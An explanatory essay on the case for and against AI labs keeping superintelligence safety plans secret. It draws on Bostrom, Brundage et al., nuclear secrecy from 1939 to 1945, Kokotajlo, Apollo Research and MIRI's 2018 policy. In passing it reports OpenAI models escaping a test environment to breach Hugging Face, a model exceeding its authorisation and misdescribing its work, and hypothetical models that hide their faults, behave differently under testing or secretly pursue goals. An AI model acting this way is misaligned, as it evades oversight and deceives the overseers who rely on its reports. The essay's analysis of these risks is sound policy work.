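# Secrecy as a reason for not publishing superintelligence safety plans

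## What is withheld, and the four reasons for withholding it

Several companies say they intend to build superintelligence, meaning an AI system that surpasses the best humans in nearly every intellectual task. Many researchers, including some at those companies, think such a system could do enormous harm if its developer lost control of it. Outsiders therefore want to see each developer's safety approach, which is an account of how it will keep a superintelligent system safe, covering goals, methods, evidence and conditions for stopping. Some developers publish parts of their approach, while others say they are building superintelligence safely but don't disclose how.

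Nobody expects a weapons laboratory to publish its blueprints, and most firms guard their trade secrets. People disagree about how far the reasons for that secrecy apply when a developer withholds its plan for keeping everyone else safe. The answer depends on which part of the plan the developer withholds and what it fears would happen if it published that part.

### Five layers of a safety approach

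It helps to split a safety approach into five layers, because a lab can publish some of them and keep the rest:

- the goal and the conditions for stopping: what the lab is trying to build, and what finding would make it halt
- the governance: who decides whether work goes ahead, and who can overrule them
- the argument for safety: the reasoning that leads from the evidence to the conclusion that the system is safe enough
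- the test results: what the lab measured, and what it found
- the technical methods: training procedures, code and the design of safeguards

OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, provides an example of each. Its Preparedness Framework is a safety framework, a document in which a developer states which capabilities it treats as dangerous and what it will do when a model reaches them. In its August 2026 post *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, OpenAI reported preliminary evidence that a coming model, Astra, might meet the framework's "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity. Knowing where the threshold is, and that a model is near it, does not help a rival train a model that good at hacking. Outsiders can also learn how much computing power a safeguard uses without learning how it works. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging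 Face breach*, put the overhead of OpenAI's new monitoring at about 20%. She also reported that OpenAI was rewriting the framework, which shows that a published condition binds a lab only until the lab revises it.

On governance, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) names a Safety Advisory Group, which may review the company's decisions about risk, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which oversees them. A chart of who reports to whom contains no machine learning. (The word "may" does leave open which decisions the group actually sees.)

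According to the same post, OpenAI now requires safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. During training, when the company is least sure that a model will do what people intend, it relies mostly on isolation and monitoring, and it gives the model no live internet access. As a model gains wider access, OpenAI relies more on the model's own good behaviour and on controls around it. An outsider can criticise this reasoning without seeing the code. For example, they could question how well the isolation holds, since in the summer of 2026 OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and breached Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

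Test results can also be published on their own. When OpenAI held back a model named GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026, CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* quoted the company's head of safety systems as saying that the model was less lazy than earlier models but fell short on staying within its authorisation and on how it described its work to users. This explanation gave OpenAI's overall judgement without the scores or the training recipe.

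A developer can publish its methods and still withhold the rest of its plan. OpenAI lists the sandboxes, virtual machines and network barriers that contain its models during training, but someone with the full specifications would still not know what test result a model needs to leave containment.

The layers do overlap. A lab cannot make a safety argument that relies on a particular technique without naming the technique, and a detailed test report can also serve as a guide to making a model misbehave. That overlap is a reason to edit a document, but a lab that publishes nothing because of it should explain why editing would not be enough.

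### The four reasons

A lab may withhold its plan because it thinks the contents are dangerous. The usual term for this danger is "information hazard", which the philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced in *Information Hazards* (2011). He defined it as a risk that arises from spreading true information, or from the chance that it will spread, where the information "may cause harm or enable some agent to cause harm". The definition does not settle whether to publish. Bostrom was cataloguing harms, and he thought that in many cases the best response is to ignore the hazard, because the benefits of information are so large.

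A few of his types of hazard are relevant to safety plans. A data hazard comes from specific data, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen. An idea hazard comes from a general idea that a competent person can develop without further help. His example is using a fission reaction to make a bomb, and he adds that merely showing that something is possible can be enough of a hint. An attention hazard arises when someone points to already public material and so shows an adversary where to look.

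The case for secrecy is serious when applied to superintelligence. A candid safety plan lists the ways the system could do catastrophic damage and the places where the safeguards are weakest, which is useful to anyone who wants to do that damage. The plan may also hint at whatever insight makes superintelligence feasible. Once the plan is published, nobody can take it back. But Bostrom himself notes that an adversary who discovers an attempt at concealment may infer that the secret is valuable. A lab that announces that it is building superintelligence but cannot say how has presumably already given adversaries some reason to infer this.

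Published safety research can also speed up the building of more powerful AI. This effect, called capability spillover, can cause harm even if nobody intends it. Work that makes a system do what its makers want also makes the system more useful, and people who understand why a system works are better placed to build a stronger one. If a control method fits only one design, publishing the method may mean publishing the design. Faster progress leaves less time for the remaining safety work. The nearest entry in Bostrom's catalogue is the development hazard, in which progress in a field creates capabilities that are harmful whoever holds them. His example is the physicists whose basic research laid the foundations for the atomic bomb. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research nonprofit, gave spillover as a reason when it stopped publishing most of its new results in 2018.

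Competition gives labs both a selfish and a public-spirited reason to withhold research. Firms profit from knowledge that their rivals lack, and may invest less in research that anyone can copy. The best source for the public-spirited reason is Bostrom's 2017 paper *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*, which considers what happens if building and testing controls takes six months after the rest of the system is finished. A lab with a long lead could spend the six months and stay ahead, but a lab with rivals close behind could do so only by letting someone less careful take the lead. The same problem arises if a safe system runs a hundred times slower than an unsafe one. And if enough teams are near the front, at least one of them will probably go ahead without adequate safeguards. On this view, a careful lab protects everyone by keeping secret whatever gives it its lead.

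This argument holds only for a lab that is ahead and would use its lead to work on safety. Bostrom warns, in a related context, that most groups will probably see themselves as exceptionally altruistic and safety-oriented whether or not they are.

The remaining reason is freedom from outside pressure. Bostrom cites a study of the Federal Open Market Committee, which sets American interest rates. After the Federal Reserve adopted a policy of publishing detailed transcripts of the committee's meetings, members voiced less dissent and the quality of debate seemed to fall. A safety team depends on people who will say that a plan does not work, and they may say so less often if their remarks could become public. Publicity also attracts investors and customers who want dates and demonstrations. Safe Superintelligence Inc., founded in 2024 to build only superintelligence, presents its insulation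 from such pressure as a safety advantage.

The Federal Reserve evidence is good evidence about transcripts, which record who said what before anyone had decided, but it does not cover the decision or the reasons for it. A lab could keep its meetings private and still publish both.

All four reasons fit within Bostrom's definition, since he counts harm to the publisher too. He calls the risk of strengthening a rival a "competitiveness hazard" and the risk of damaging one's own reputation an "embarrassment hazard". So when a lab calls its plan hazardous, it helps to ask who would be harmed. Harm to the lab's market position belongs under competition, and the hazard argument is clearer when it covers only harm to everyone else.

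### Which kinds of openness Bostrom favours

Defenders of secrecy can often use the argument about the lead in Bostrom's 2017 paper, but the paper's conclusions are more selective than a general case for secrecy. Bostrom treats openness as having several dimensions, each a matter of degree, and judges them against two problems. The control problem is how to design AI systems that do what their designers intend. The political problem is how to get the people or institutions that hold such systems to use them for the common good.

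Bostrom is most wary of openness about science and source code. In the near term, he expects it to do good by spreading useful techniques. Near the end of a race to superintelligence, it would leave many developers at about the same level, which would remove the option of pausing or accepting a slower but safer system. If that critical stage is far off, anything a lab publishes today would have spread by then anyway, so the argument against publishing is much weaker. A lab might therefore publish openly at first and stop later. Bostrom sees a drawback in this too, because a policy of openness that a lab can reverse doesn't commit it to sharing the benefits.

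He calls openness about safety techniques and risk analysis "unambiguously good", provided it does not spill over too much into other kinds of openness. His main reason is that people fool themselves about safety more easily than about capability. Builders get prompt and objective feedback when a system performs badly, but may get none until late when a system is unsafe. Groupthink therefore distorts judgements of safety more, and outside critics do more to correct it. He compares this to the dispute over experiments that make flu viruses more transmissible, in which flu researchers and the epidemiologists next door to them took opposite sides. He also suspects that outsiders are more likely to work on safety than on performance, since safety benefits everyone and insiders have more to gain from performance.

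Openness about capabilities, and about how fast a lab expects them to grow, gives governments and the public time to prepare and helps them forecast the risks. But in a simple model that Bostrom built with Stuart Armstrong and Carl Shulman, more transparency about capabilities makes the race worse, even when it reveals nothing that helps anyone design a system.

He generally welcomes openness about values, goals and governance. It favours projects whose aims many people can support. It may also lower the pressure to cut corners, because a competitor who expects to gain from a rival's success has less reason to race.

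Applied to the five layers, this reasoning favors publishing goals, governance and the argument for safety. It also favors publishing safety methods, unless they reveal too much about capabilities. Test results about how safe a model is belong with safety methods, and results about how powerful it is belong with capabilities. The argument about the lead applies fully only to the science and code behind the system itself.

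One objection to publishing the top layer is that a rival who knows exactly what finding will make a lab pause also knows when to overtake it. This is a real drawback, but it has to be weighed against the rival's reassurance that the lab will pause at all. Bostrom calls his conclusions tentative, and he wrote when Google, Facebook, Microsoft and Baidu all regularly presented their latest work at conferences. He assumed that safety work would be fairly open whatever else happened. Labs that withhold their safety work have made that assumption doubtful, but his reasons for wanting safety work to be open do not depend on the assumption.

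### The objection: trust and oversight

Critics of secrecy argue that outsiders cannot tell a sound private plan from a poor one, or from no plan at all. They can argue this without claiming that private plans are bad. Suppose there are three labs, one in each position, and all three are equally likely to say "we have a plan, but we cannot share it". Hearing this would not help a listener work out which lab was speaking, so it should not change what they believe about the lab's plan. They may still have other grounds for confidence, such as the lab's record.

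In *Toward Trustworthy AI Development*, Brundage, Avin and colleagues (2020) make two complaints about the ethics principles that AI companies publish: outsiders are poorly equipped to judge whether a developer acts on its principles, and they cannot hold it to account when it does not. Both complaints apply with more force to a plan nobody has seen. They describe separate problems of trust (whether to believe the lab) and oversight (whether anyone can correct it).

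Someone may have excellent reasons to trust a lab's founders but no means of stopping them if they make a mistake. A regulator may also have full power over a company it does not believe. A lab's sincerity is only limited reassurance, because an honest lab can be wrong, and Bostrom's point about self-deception applies to honest people in particular. Publishing a plan does not by itself create oversight if nobody who reads it has the power to act on it.

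As a remedy, Brundage and colleagues propose that developers make verifiable claims, meaning falsifiable statements that people can test against evidence and argument. They concede that some important claims cannot be verified, and that verification without oversight bodies would not be enough. They also think verifiable claims would ease the pressure to cut corners for a competitive edge. Part of the competitive reason for withholding then becomes a reason to disclose, because a lab that hides its precautions gives its rivals no reason to slow down.

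Their analogy is air travel. Passengers trust an aircraft manufacturer because of the norms, laws and institutions that govern aircraft safety, not because of the manufacturer's publicity. Hardly any passengers have read the engineering documents. So the objection requires review by someone competent and independent of the lab, but not that everyone see everything.

Bostrom is also suspicious of secrecy, despite his interest in dangerous knowledge. He observes that policies restricting information have often served special interests, and that outsiders often have reason to be sceptical when insiders say their dealings need protection from scrutiny.

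### Three questions for each case

A reason for withholding one layer of a plan may not apply to the others. For example, a lab may have a strong reason to hide its training code and none to hide the name of the committee that can stop a training run. Yet a reason that covers one layer is often used to justify withholding all five.

Secrecy may only delay the spread of information, because researchers change employers, competitors study one another's products, and several groups may reach the same idea within months. A six-month delay could matter a great deal just before the first superintelligent system is built but very little ten years earlier, so a lab that relies on this reason needs some estimate of how close that system is.

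A confidential review would let outsiders check the plan without publication. Reviewers examine unpublished material and may report their conclusions but not the material itself. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has done similar work. In early 2026 one of its staff spent three weeks attacking some of the internal monitoring and security systems at Anthropic, another leading AI developer, and found several new vulnerabilities. If a lab could allow a confidential review but has not, its reason for not publishing the plan does not explain why no outsider has checked it.

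## Nuclear secrecy, 1939–1945, and the argument against training AGI in secret

In 1939, nuclear physicists had to decide which results to withhold, and both sides of the argument about AI secrecy now cite what they did. A few kept useful results from Nazi Germany, which is good evidence that scientists can keep secrets voluntarily. But Stalin knew more about the bomb project that followed than the US Congress did, and only a handful of physicists checked whether a bomb might ignite the atmosphere.

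### Szilard's campaign

In 1933 the Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction, in which a neutron hits an atom and frees two more neutrons, which then hit other atoms. He saw that it might power a bomb, and he persuaded the British government to keep his patent secret. In 1938 scientists discovered fission, the splitting of uranium by neutrons. If fission released enough new neutrons, a chain reaction in uranium would be possible.

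The historian Spencer Weart, in *Scientists with a secret* (1976), reconstructed what happened next from letters and interviews. Szilard asked Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, to keep fission research quiet, and Fermi answered "Nuts!" Both men thought they were being conservative. Fermi wanted to play down a possibility he considered remote, while Szilard wanted to take precautions as if it were real. In March 1939 experiments at Columbia showed that fission releases neutrons. Szilard and another Hungarian physicist, Edward Teller, argued for holding the papers back, and Fermi gave way because he was in the minority.

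Under their scheme, physicists would still send papers to journals to establish who had discovered what, but the journals would delay printing them. Cooperating laboratories in the United States, Britain, France and Denmark would receive the manuscripts, so colleagues could keep checking one another's work. Two prominent British physicists supported the plan, and a rival group in Washington promised to cooperate. Niels Bohr went along with it, although he doubted that anyone could keep important results from military experts.

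Frédéric Joliot-Curie, who led the team in Paris, refused. He believed in the international fellowship of scientists, and he didn't expect everyone to honour a pact that, as far as he knew, came from two refugees on the edge of the Columbia group. He worried that his team might struggle to raise money for work on nuclear power if it published second. He also doubted that papers circulating in four countries would stay out of German and Soviet hands. In April his team published an estimate that each fission released between three and four neutrons. Physicists in Germany and Britain wrote to their governments about uranium soon afterwards. German officials held a secret meeting on fission a week after the paper appeared (Ord, *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*, 2022).

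One refusal was enough to end the scheme. Ord connects the episode to the "unilateralist's curse", in which any one of several groups can publish, so the group most optimistic about the consequences decides for all of them. An AI lab faces the same problem when it withholds a discovery its rivals are also close to making.

The war made physicists more willing to keep their research secret. After two Berkeley physicists published the discovery of a new element, neptunium, in June 1940, colleagues as far away as Britain protested that the paper revealed too much. Gregory Breit of the University of Wisconsin then asked journal editors to send him papers on fission before printing them. A committee of physicists reviewed the papers by post, released the harmless ones and circulated the sensitive ones to a small number of researchers. Breit promised to publish the withheld papers eventually, with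 their original dates. According to Weart, American fission research was under complete censorship within a few weeks, without government involvement.

### How much the withheld results mattered

The most famous withheld result is a measurement of how readily carbon absorbs neutrons. A reactor running on natural uranium needs a moderator, a material that slows neutrons without absorbing many of them. In spring 1940, Fermi and his student Herbert Anderson found that graphite, a form of carbon, absorbs very few. Szilard asked Fermi not to publish the result. Fermi lost his temper, but George Pegram, the senior physicist overseeing the Columbia group, eventually made the same request.

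German physicists made their own measurement later that year and wrongly concluded that carbon absorbs too many neutrons. They turned to heavy water, but never got enough of it. Weart thinks publishing the American number "might conceivably" have changed the course of the war.

Ord is less sure. In 1940, Soviet physicists published an accurate measurement for graphite in the leading American physics journal, and the Germans don't appear to have noticed it. A paper by Fermi, who had just won a Nobel Prize, would have been harder to miss. The German project had other troubles. Nazi policies had driven many of the country's best physicists abroad, the Allies repeatedly sabotaged the heavy water plant in Norway, and the Germans didn't try an efficient reactor layout until February 1945. American secrecy probably removed one chance to correct the German mistake, but it didn't cause the mistake,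 and nobody can show that it denied Germany a bomb.

A second withheld paper shows how much the value of a delay depends on the rival. In May 1940 Louis Turner of Princeton worked out on paper that a reactor could turn ordinary uranium into a new fissionable element, now called plutonium, and Szilard persuaded him to delay publication. By Ord's dating, German scientists had the same idea two months later. Soviet scientists got it from spies in 1943. Even in the Soviet case, the effect of withholding Turner's paper is uncertain, because the neptunium paper had been in print for almost three years before the Soviets used it.

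All these results belong to the technical layer of a plan. They were numbers and ideas that a competent rival could use immediately, and the best evidence for nuclear secrecy is about results like these.

### What the secrecy failed to hide

The Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov noticed that American work on fission had disappeared from the journals, inferred that the Americans were building a bomb, and in 1942 urged Stalin to start a Soviet project. The silence was informative because the same people had published freely before. Ord dates the Soviet inference to 1940 and doubts that the Americans could realistically have prevented it.

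It's hard to say how much Flerov's inference mattered, because Stalin had better sources. In September 1941 John Cairncross, a private secretary to a British minister, passed Soviet intelligence a summary of the MAUD report, which set out what the British knew about making a bomb. The head of the American uranium committee had received the full report but filed it without showing it to his scientists. The Soviets therefore learned the report's findings at about the same time as the Americans who needed them, or slightly earlier. Later spies supplied detailed designs from Los Alamos, the laboratory where the Americans built the bomb. One Soviet estimate put the total at 10,000 typed pages, and historians often estimate that the material saved the Soviet project a year or two.

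On this evidence, Ord expects that even an AI group with security as good as Los Alamos's would lose its key ideas within two months to two years. If so, a lab can't count on a long lead in which to make a powerful system safe after building it. He concedes that only the Soviets spied this well, and that their success depended partly on sympathy for communism among scientists.

The American government also tried partial disclosure. Three days after the bombing of Nagasaki, it released the Smyth Report, which described reactors and plutonium production but left out the most difficult part of the plutonium bomb, a method of compressing the metal with explosives. Scientists then knew what they could discuss without risking prison. The first edition mentioned a reactor problem that the censors had meant to omit, and the second edition left the sentence out. Soviet readers compared the two editions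 line by line and inferred from the deletion that the problem was important. Partial publication can work, but the editing has to be finished before the first release.

By then Szilard, the best-known advocate of secrecy, had changed his emphasis. CERN Courier names him among the Chicago scientists who tried to tell policymakers that the ideas behind the bomb could not stay secret.

### The ignition calculation

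In July 1942 Robert Oppenheimer brought a group of theorists to Berkeley to discuss bomb design. *The earliest DT nuclear fusion discoveries* (2023) lists eight others in the room, including Teller, Hans Bethe and Emil Konopinski. That summer, Teller pointed out that a nuclear explosion would be hotter than any earlier event on Earth. The heat might make nitrogen in the air, or hydrogen in the oceans, start to fuse. If that fusion released energy faster than the hot region lost it, the reaction would spread around the world.

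Oppenheimer took the idea seriously enough to tell his superior, Arthur Compton, who later recalled thinking that Nazi rule would be better than running such a risk. The theorists did more calculations, found that Teller's assumptions had been far too pessimistic, and concluded that a runaway reaction was impossible.

The Berkeley group was right, but Ord thinks they did their calculation under poor conditions. Secrecy ruled out external review, and they wanted their country to have the bomb. He compares their work with the calculation for the 1954 Castle Bravo test, in which Los Alamos scientists assumed that one form of lithium in a hydrogen bomb would contribute nothing. It contributed more than the form they were relying on, and the bomb exploded with three times the predicted force. Those scientists had spent longer on their calculation than the Berkeley group and knew more about fusion.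 Ord argues that for a question about the end of the world, the chance of a serious error should have been below 1%, and Castle Bravo makes it hard to believe that it was.

He also suggests that, even under wartime secrecy, the project could have appointed a team to make the best case against going ahead, or asked a separate group of physicists to work on the problem without seeing the first group's reasoning. So although secrecy explains why the public had no say, it does not explain why so few of the physicists with clearance took part.

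The ignition calculation was an argument for safety, not instructions for building a bomb. Publishing it in 1942 would still have helped Germany by revealing that serious physicists expected a bomb to work. But if the calculation had shown that a bomb would ignite the atmosphere, the Americans would have needed to tell the Germans, since a German bomb would have done the same.

### Kokotajlo's argument

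Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, applies this history to artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI system about as good as the best humans at all cognitive tasks. He made the case in April 2025 in the AI Futures Project's *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*.

He begins by predicting that AGI may well arrive before 2030 and that its developer will probably keep it secret for some months. He guesses that companies already have new capabilities three to nine months before announcing them. He expects this gap to grow with AGI, because the company's leaders will fear a public backlash, faster-moving competitors and a government shutdown. He also expects them to use the system during those months to automate their research and build stronger systems.

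As a result, a few dozen people will have to work out whether the system can be trusted. A similarly small group of company leaders and some executive branch officials will read their reports and decide which warnings to act on. Kokotajlo says they would have to settle questions such as whether the system should obey its makers even if they have become corrupt, and whether to accept a delay and a weaker system in exchange for a redesign that might let researchers monitor its thoughts. He expects disputes as serious as the one over igniting the atmosphere, "only with fewer calculations and more speculation". The White House could bring in outside experts, but each one would increase the risk of a leak.

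Under these conditions, he expects mistakes to go uncorrected. Some faults in an AI system's goals would lead it to stop its developers from noticing them. Once such a system is more capable than its developers and has wide access to their computers, a single fault of this kind could be catastrophic. He predicts that the small group will most likely believe its systems are safe when they are misaligned, meaning that their goals differ from what was intended.

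Even if the systems are safe, a tiny group would control them. The group could use them to take over the government, or for something smaller, such as protecting itself from prosecution for risks it had taken earlier. Kokotajlo thinks even well-meaning people would be tempted.

The prediction of secrecy has only partly held up. OpenAI warned the public about Astra's hacking ability before releasing the model, contrary to the default behavior Kokotajlo expected. But Astra was close to release, and OpenAI chose what to reveal and when. A company a few months from AGI would have much more reason to stay quiet.

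### Why he changed his mind

Kokotajlo used to think that openness shortens the leader's lead and lets a competitor who cuts corners win. He gives three reasons for changing his mind.

He now thinks rivals are already racing about as fast as they can, whether or not anyone announces a milestone. He expects the Chinese government to find out through spying and hacking even if the American public does not, just as the Manhattan Project (the American bomb programme) stayed hidden from Congress but not from the Soviet Union. He says it was kept from Congress partly for fear that Congress would cut its funding.

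He had also treated openness as a single scale, from secret projects to free publication of model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). He now favours something in between, where the public knows what the systems can do and scientists can study them, but terrorists can't get the weights. He had also assumed that the way to keep bad people from seizing power was for good people to build AGI first. He no longer trusts anyone with that much power, and he thinks there are ways to avoid concentrating it.

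His proposals follow from this, although he says he is less confident in them than in the argument:

- Chief executives would promise publicly not to train AGI in secret.
- Once its models reached a set score on certain benchmarks, a company would publish the best scores of its internal systems.
- At least ten thousand outside researchers would get monitored access to every model the company was still using internally.
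- The company would publish a safety case and keep it up to date, and its employees could criticise it in public without asking permission.

Kokotajlo admits that bad actors would learn some things sooner. In return, he expects ten to a thousand times as much brainpower to go into checking the systems, though the size of that gain is a guess. The same few people would still make the decisions, but more people would argue with them. A system that can deceive its developers might also deceive outsiders, but outsiders would bring different methods and have less to lose from finding a problem.

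### Would disclosure help other companies?

The comparison with Stalin shows only that a determined foreign state may learn a secret anyway. American AI companies don't have a state's intelligence services working for them, so disclosure could speed up domestic competitors, and developers who release their models openly, even if the Chinese government learned nothing from it. Disclosure would show these competitors which research directions work and help them raise money. They might also train their own models on the stronger model's answers, a technique known as distillation.

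This objection is stronger against some of Kokotajlo's proposals than others. A company can leave training details out of a safety case, but publishing internal capability scores would reveal more. Ord argues that one of the most important nuclear secrets was that a bomb was feasible, since governments hesitated to spend huge sums on something that might not work, and the Soviets expanded their project right after Hiroshima. A published score could similarly encourage investors to spend more. Kokotajlo's answer, that rivals are already racing as hard as they can, is plausible for the largest companies but less so for a smaller one that is short of money.

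Giving outsiders access carries the greatest risk of distillation. A company could reduce this risk by limiting how much each researcher uses the model and having people check a sample of the transcripts. Even ten thousand monitored researchers would be far fewer users than a public release would bring.

It also matters whether one company discloses or all of them do. A careful company that publishes alone may help a reckless one catch up. If every company had to publish, the reckless one would have to as well, and the careful ones would learn from what it published. Disclosure would still speed up development somewhat, but as with Bostrom's argument about the lead, this makes things less safe only if the leading company would have spent the extra time on safety.

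### Apollo Research on internal deployment

Kokotajlo's argument rests on how companies use models before anyone outside sees them. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) examines this use. The report comes from Apollo Research, an organisation that studies deceptive behaviour in AI models, and defines internal deployment as making a system available only to the organisation that developed it.

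They expect the gap to grow for commercial reasons. Using a model to do the work of AI researchers may be worth far more than selling access to it, and keeping it off the market prevents competitors from examining it. Their evidence that this had already begun was weak, as they acknowledge. OpenAI had GPT-4 for six months before releasing it, and took more than a year to make its Voice Engine available after finishing it. Those delays show that a gap existed, but OpenAI used at least the second one partly for safety work.

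The report gives another reason to think the hidden period is the riskier one. Companies test and restrict the models they sell to keep customers and protect their reputations, but they have less incentive to do so for models that only employees use. Staff may work with versions that never refuse a harmful request. An internal model may also be able to read and change the company's code, including the code that trains its successor. Stix and colleagues worry most about a model that secretly pursues its own goals while doing AI research, and about a company gaining enormous power without the government noticing.

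Their remedy is more private than Kokotajlo's. Companies would share capabilities, test results and safety measures with selected staff and government agencies before using a system internally, and two internal bodies would supervise its use. The report found similar targeted disclosure in the rules for dangerous pathogens, new chemicals and pesticides. The remedy resembles Szilard's plan for circulating manuscripts among trusted laboratories, and it avoids most of the risk of helping competitors. But it does little to prevent concentration of power if the officials who receive the information belong to the small group Kokotajlo worries about. Governments have since begun to legislate on internal use, though *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) finds that most disclosure duties still begin when a company releases a system externally.

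### Where the nuclear comparison breaks down

The physicists of 1940 were keeping a weapon from a wartime enemy, whereas a private AI company that withholds its safety approach is keeping it from the people it is supposed to protect. Ord himself warns that AI is not a weapon in the same sense and that the world is not on the brink of total war.

Another difference favours secrecy. After stealing the bomb designs, the Soviets still had to find uranium and build the plants. The American project employed about 125,000 people at its peak, and about two thirds of its money went on construction. Someone who steals the weights of an AI model has the finished product and needs only computers to run it. The case for keeping weights secret is therefore stronger than it was for most nuclear papers, and Kokotajlo does not propose publishing weights.

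The safety questions also differ. The Berkeley theorists could use known physics to work out whether a bomb would ignite the nitrogen in the atmosphere, which is why such a small group could get the answer right. Kokotajlo points out that SpaceX's rockets still blow up even though the company simulates them using well-understood laws, and nobody has comparable laws for predicting what goals a model will acquire in training. A few dozen insiders are therefore more likely to be wrong about AI than nine physicists were about nitrogen. Outsiders lack those laws too, so letting them examine the question would bring more criticism but no proof.

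Unlike nitrogen, an AI model might also behave differently when it is being tested, so a reviewer who reads only the developer's report could be relying on tests that the model had learned to pass. Outside researchers would need to work with the model itself to check for this, and of Kokotajlo's proposals, that is the one that would help competitors most.

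## MIRI's nondisclosure policy, 2018–2020

In 2018 MIRI decided to withhold ideas whose uses nobody could yet name, whereas the physicists of 1940 had withheld measurements that a rival could have used immediately. MIRI is a nonprofit with no product to protect, so its policy offers a case for secrecy that has no commercial motive. It published its reasons at length, along with the drawbacks it expected, and in 2020 it reported that the main secret project had mostly failed.

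### What MIRI stopped publishing

In November 2018, MIRI (2018) announced that its research would be "nondisclosed-by-default". Most results would stay internal unless someone explicitly decided to release them, usually because they expected a specific benefit to safety. Nate Soares, then MIRI's executive director, signed the post, though other staff wrote parts of it. He did not say who would make these decisions.

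Soares called the aim of the research "deconfusion", meaning reaching the point where people can think about a topic without constantly talking nonsense. Even the best mathematicians of 1700 were confused about infinity, but students today can avoid that confusion because Georg Cantor and others have since worked out coherent concepts. Soares thought AI researchers were similarly confused about what it means to aim a powerful system at a goal, and he worried that they could build AGI without ever clearing this up. Human brains evolved without anyone understanding how they work, and people now pursue ice cream and use birth control regardless of the effect on their genes.

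Since 2017 MIRI had been looking for a different way to build AI. Developers train today's systems by gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts the numbers in a network to reduce its errors, and the resulting systems are hard to interpret. MIRI wanted foundations that were as broadly useful as gradient descent but transparent from the start. Its staff wrote software to test their ideas, much of it in the programming language Haskell. Soares published these themes but kept the technical details private. Of the five layers of a safety approach, MIRI disclosed its goal and its broad reasoning but withheld methods and results.

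### Haste, unfinished ideas and focus

Much of Soares's case is about speed. He considered AGI a likely cause of existential catastrophe, and recent progress in machine learning had alarmed many of his colleagues. He thought MIRI would reach the important insights sooner if its researchers spent less time writing papers and defending hunches to strangers who didn't share them. This is a real trade-off for a small team, but it only explains why MIRI would write less, not why staff would withhold existing notes from a researcher who asked to see them.

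Soares also doubted that outsiders would gain much from unfinished work. He compared it to Michael Faraday's discoveries about electromagnetism, which Faraday recorded in hundreds of pages of laboratory notes and James Clerk Maxwell later condensed into a few equations. Most scientists could ignore the notes and wait for the equations. Soares thought MIRI's work was still at the notes stage. Machine learning researchers had no use for logical induction, MIRI's method for assigning sensible probabilities to mathematical statements, and people who read MIRI's papers often misunderstood why it had written them.

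The comparison also supports publishing, since Maxwell, as Soares says, found his equations by reading Faraday. If Faraday had kept his notes private, Maxwell would have lost a great deal, even though most physicists would have lost nothing at first. Soares admitted that a few researchers outside MIRI cared about the same problems and that the policy would make it harder to work with them.

Another reason was focus. Soares said that early scientific work has often come from solitary or isolated people, perhaps because they didn't have to keep translating new ideas into the language everyone else used. He added that many startup founders find it useful to work in stealth, though he did not treat this as a major consideration on its own.

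### Interval arithmetic and probability theory

Soares also worried about capability spillover, and he explained the worry with two pieces of mathematics.

Computers round numbers, so errors can build up over a long calculation. Interval arithmetic keeps track of how large those errors could be. Each operation takes and returns a lower and an upper bound instead of a single number. If a number lies between 3.9 and 4.1, for example, its square root lies between about 1.97 and 2.03. Interval arithmetic doesn't make calculations faster, so someone who discovered it could publish it without speeding up the matrix multiplications that neural networks depend on. Soares wrote that if MIRI's insights turned out to be like this, MIRI should spread them as widely as possible.

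Probability theory was central to how people discovered machine learning, and researchers still use it to understand their algorithms, even though it cannot classify images by itself and a programmer can build an image classifier without thinking much about it. A theory of how to build AI that people can aim might similarly give capabilities researchers new directions to explore, even if nobody intended it to.

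Soares could not tell in advance which kind of insight MIRI would find. The applications of a new concept may take five or ten years to appear, so he favoured caution and "potentially very long delays".

Soares thought this danger was greater if AGI was far away. If deep learning was already close to AGI, nobody would have time to turn MIRI's concepts into better AI systems, and publishing them would do little harm. MIRI's staff disagreed about how close AGI was, and he did not want a policy that was safe only if AGI came soon. Bostrom thought the argument against publishing was weakest when the critical stage was far off, but he was considering how close rivals would be to one another at the end of a race, while Soares was considering how soon anyone would reach AGI. An idea published decades early may reach every competitor, which would make AGI arrive sooner without changing who is ahead.

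Soares described many alignment insights as "potentially capabilities-relevant until proven harmless", where alignment means getting AI systems to pursue the goals their makers intend. Nobody can prove that an idea will never have applications, so an organisation that followed this rule strictly could withhold almost any basic research forever. MIRI was less strict and continued to publish some of its mathematical work. Secrecy would also probably have made little difference in the probability example, because many people developed probability theory over several centuries, and if one of them had kept a result secret, someone else would probably have found it long before it mattered to AI. Soares mostly offered reasons for worry rather than measurements of how much published safety research has sped up capabilities.

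### Thinking more freely in private

Soares said that he and several colleagues noticed the possibility of spillover was making them flinch away from ideas before they had checked the consequences. MIRI then tried closed retreats and closed rooms, where everyone knew that nothing would be shared without a tedious approval process. Researchers reported that they could think more freely and brainstorm more widely there. The new policy let them share an idea with colleagues before deciding whether it was dangerous.

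This argument is more interesting than the one about saving time, because it suggests that openness can stop people from having the ideas at all. The evidence for it is thin, though. The researchers were reporting on themselves, and they knew what the closed rooms were for. They were also on a retreat. MIRI's end-of-year update (2020) noted that small research retreats seem to produce an unusual number of good conversations, and attributed much of their energy to novelty and limited length. Some of what the researchers attributed to privacy may have come from being on a retreat.

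Even if the effect is large, it mostly applies to the search for new ideas, not to conditions for stopping that a company has already worked out. Soares said he was describing how he thought about the decision, not offering an argument that should persuade any rational person in his position to make the same one.

### The costs Soares expected

Soares gave an unusually frank list of what the policy would cost:

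- MIRI would find it harder to attract new researchers and to judge them, because it would have fewer chances to try out collaborations.
- Researchers elsewhere would make slower progress without MIRI's insights.
- MIRI would get less useful feedback from visitors and from scientists in other places.
- Donors would struggle to tell whether the work deserved their money.
- Keeping research private would itself take effort and strain relationships.

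He expected these drawbacks to be substantial. MIRI would try to offset some of the damage to recruitment, and he was not very worried about slowing down other researchers, but he thought MIRI would probably feel the full effect of the rest. MIRI had also not adopted the policy years earlier because of these drawbacks. By 2018 it had more money and no longer thought outreach was what it did best, so it could accept being less visible.

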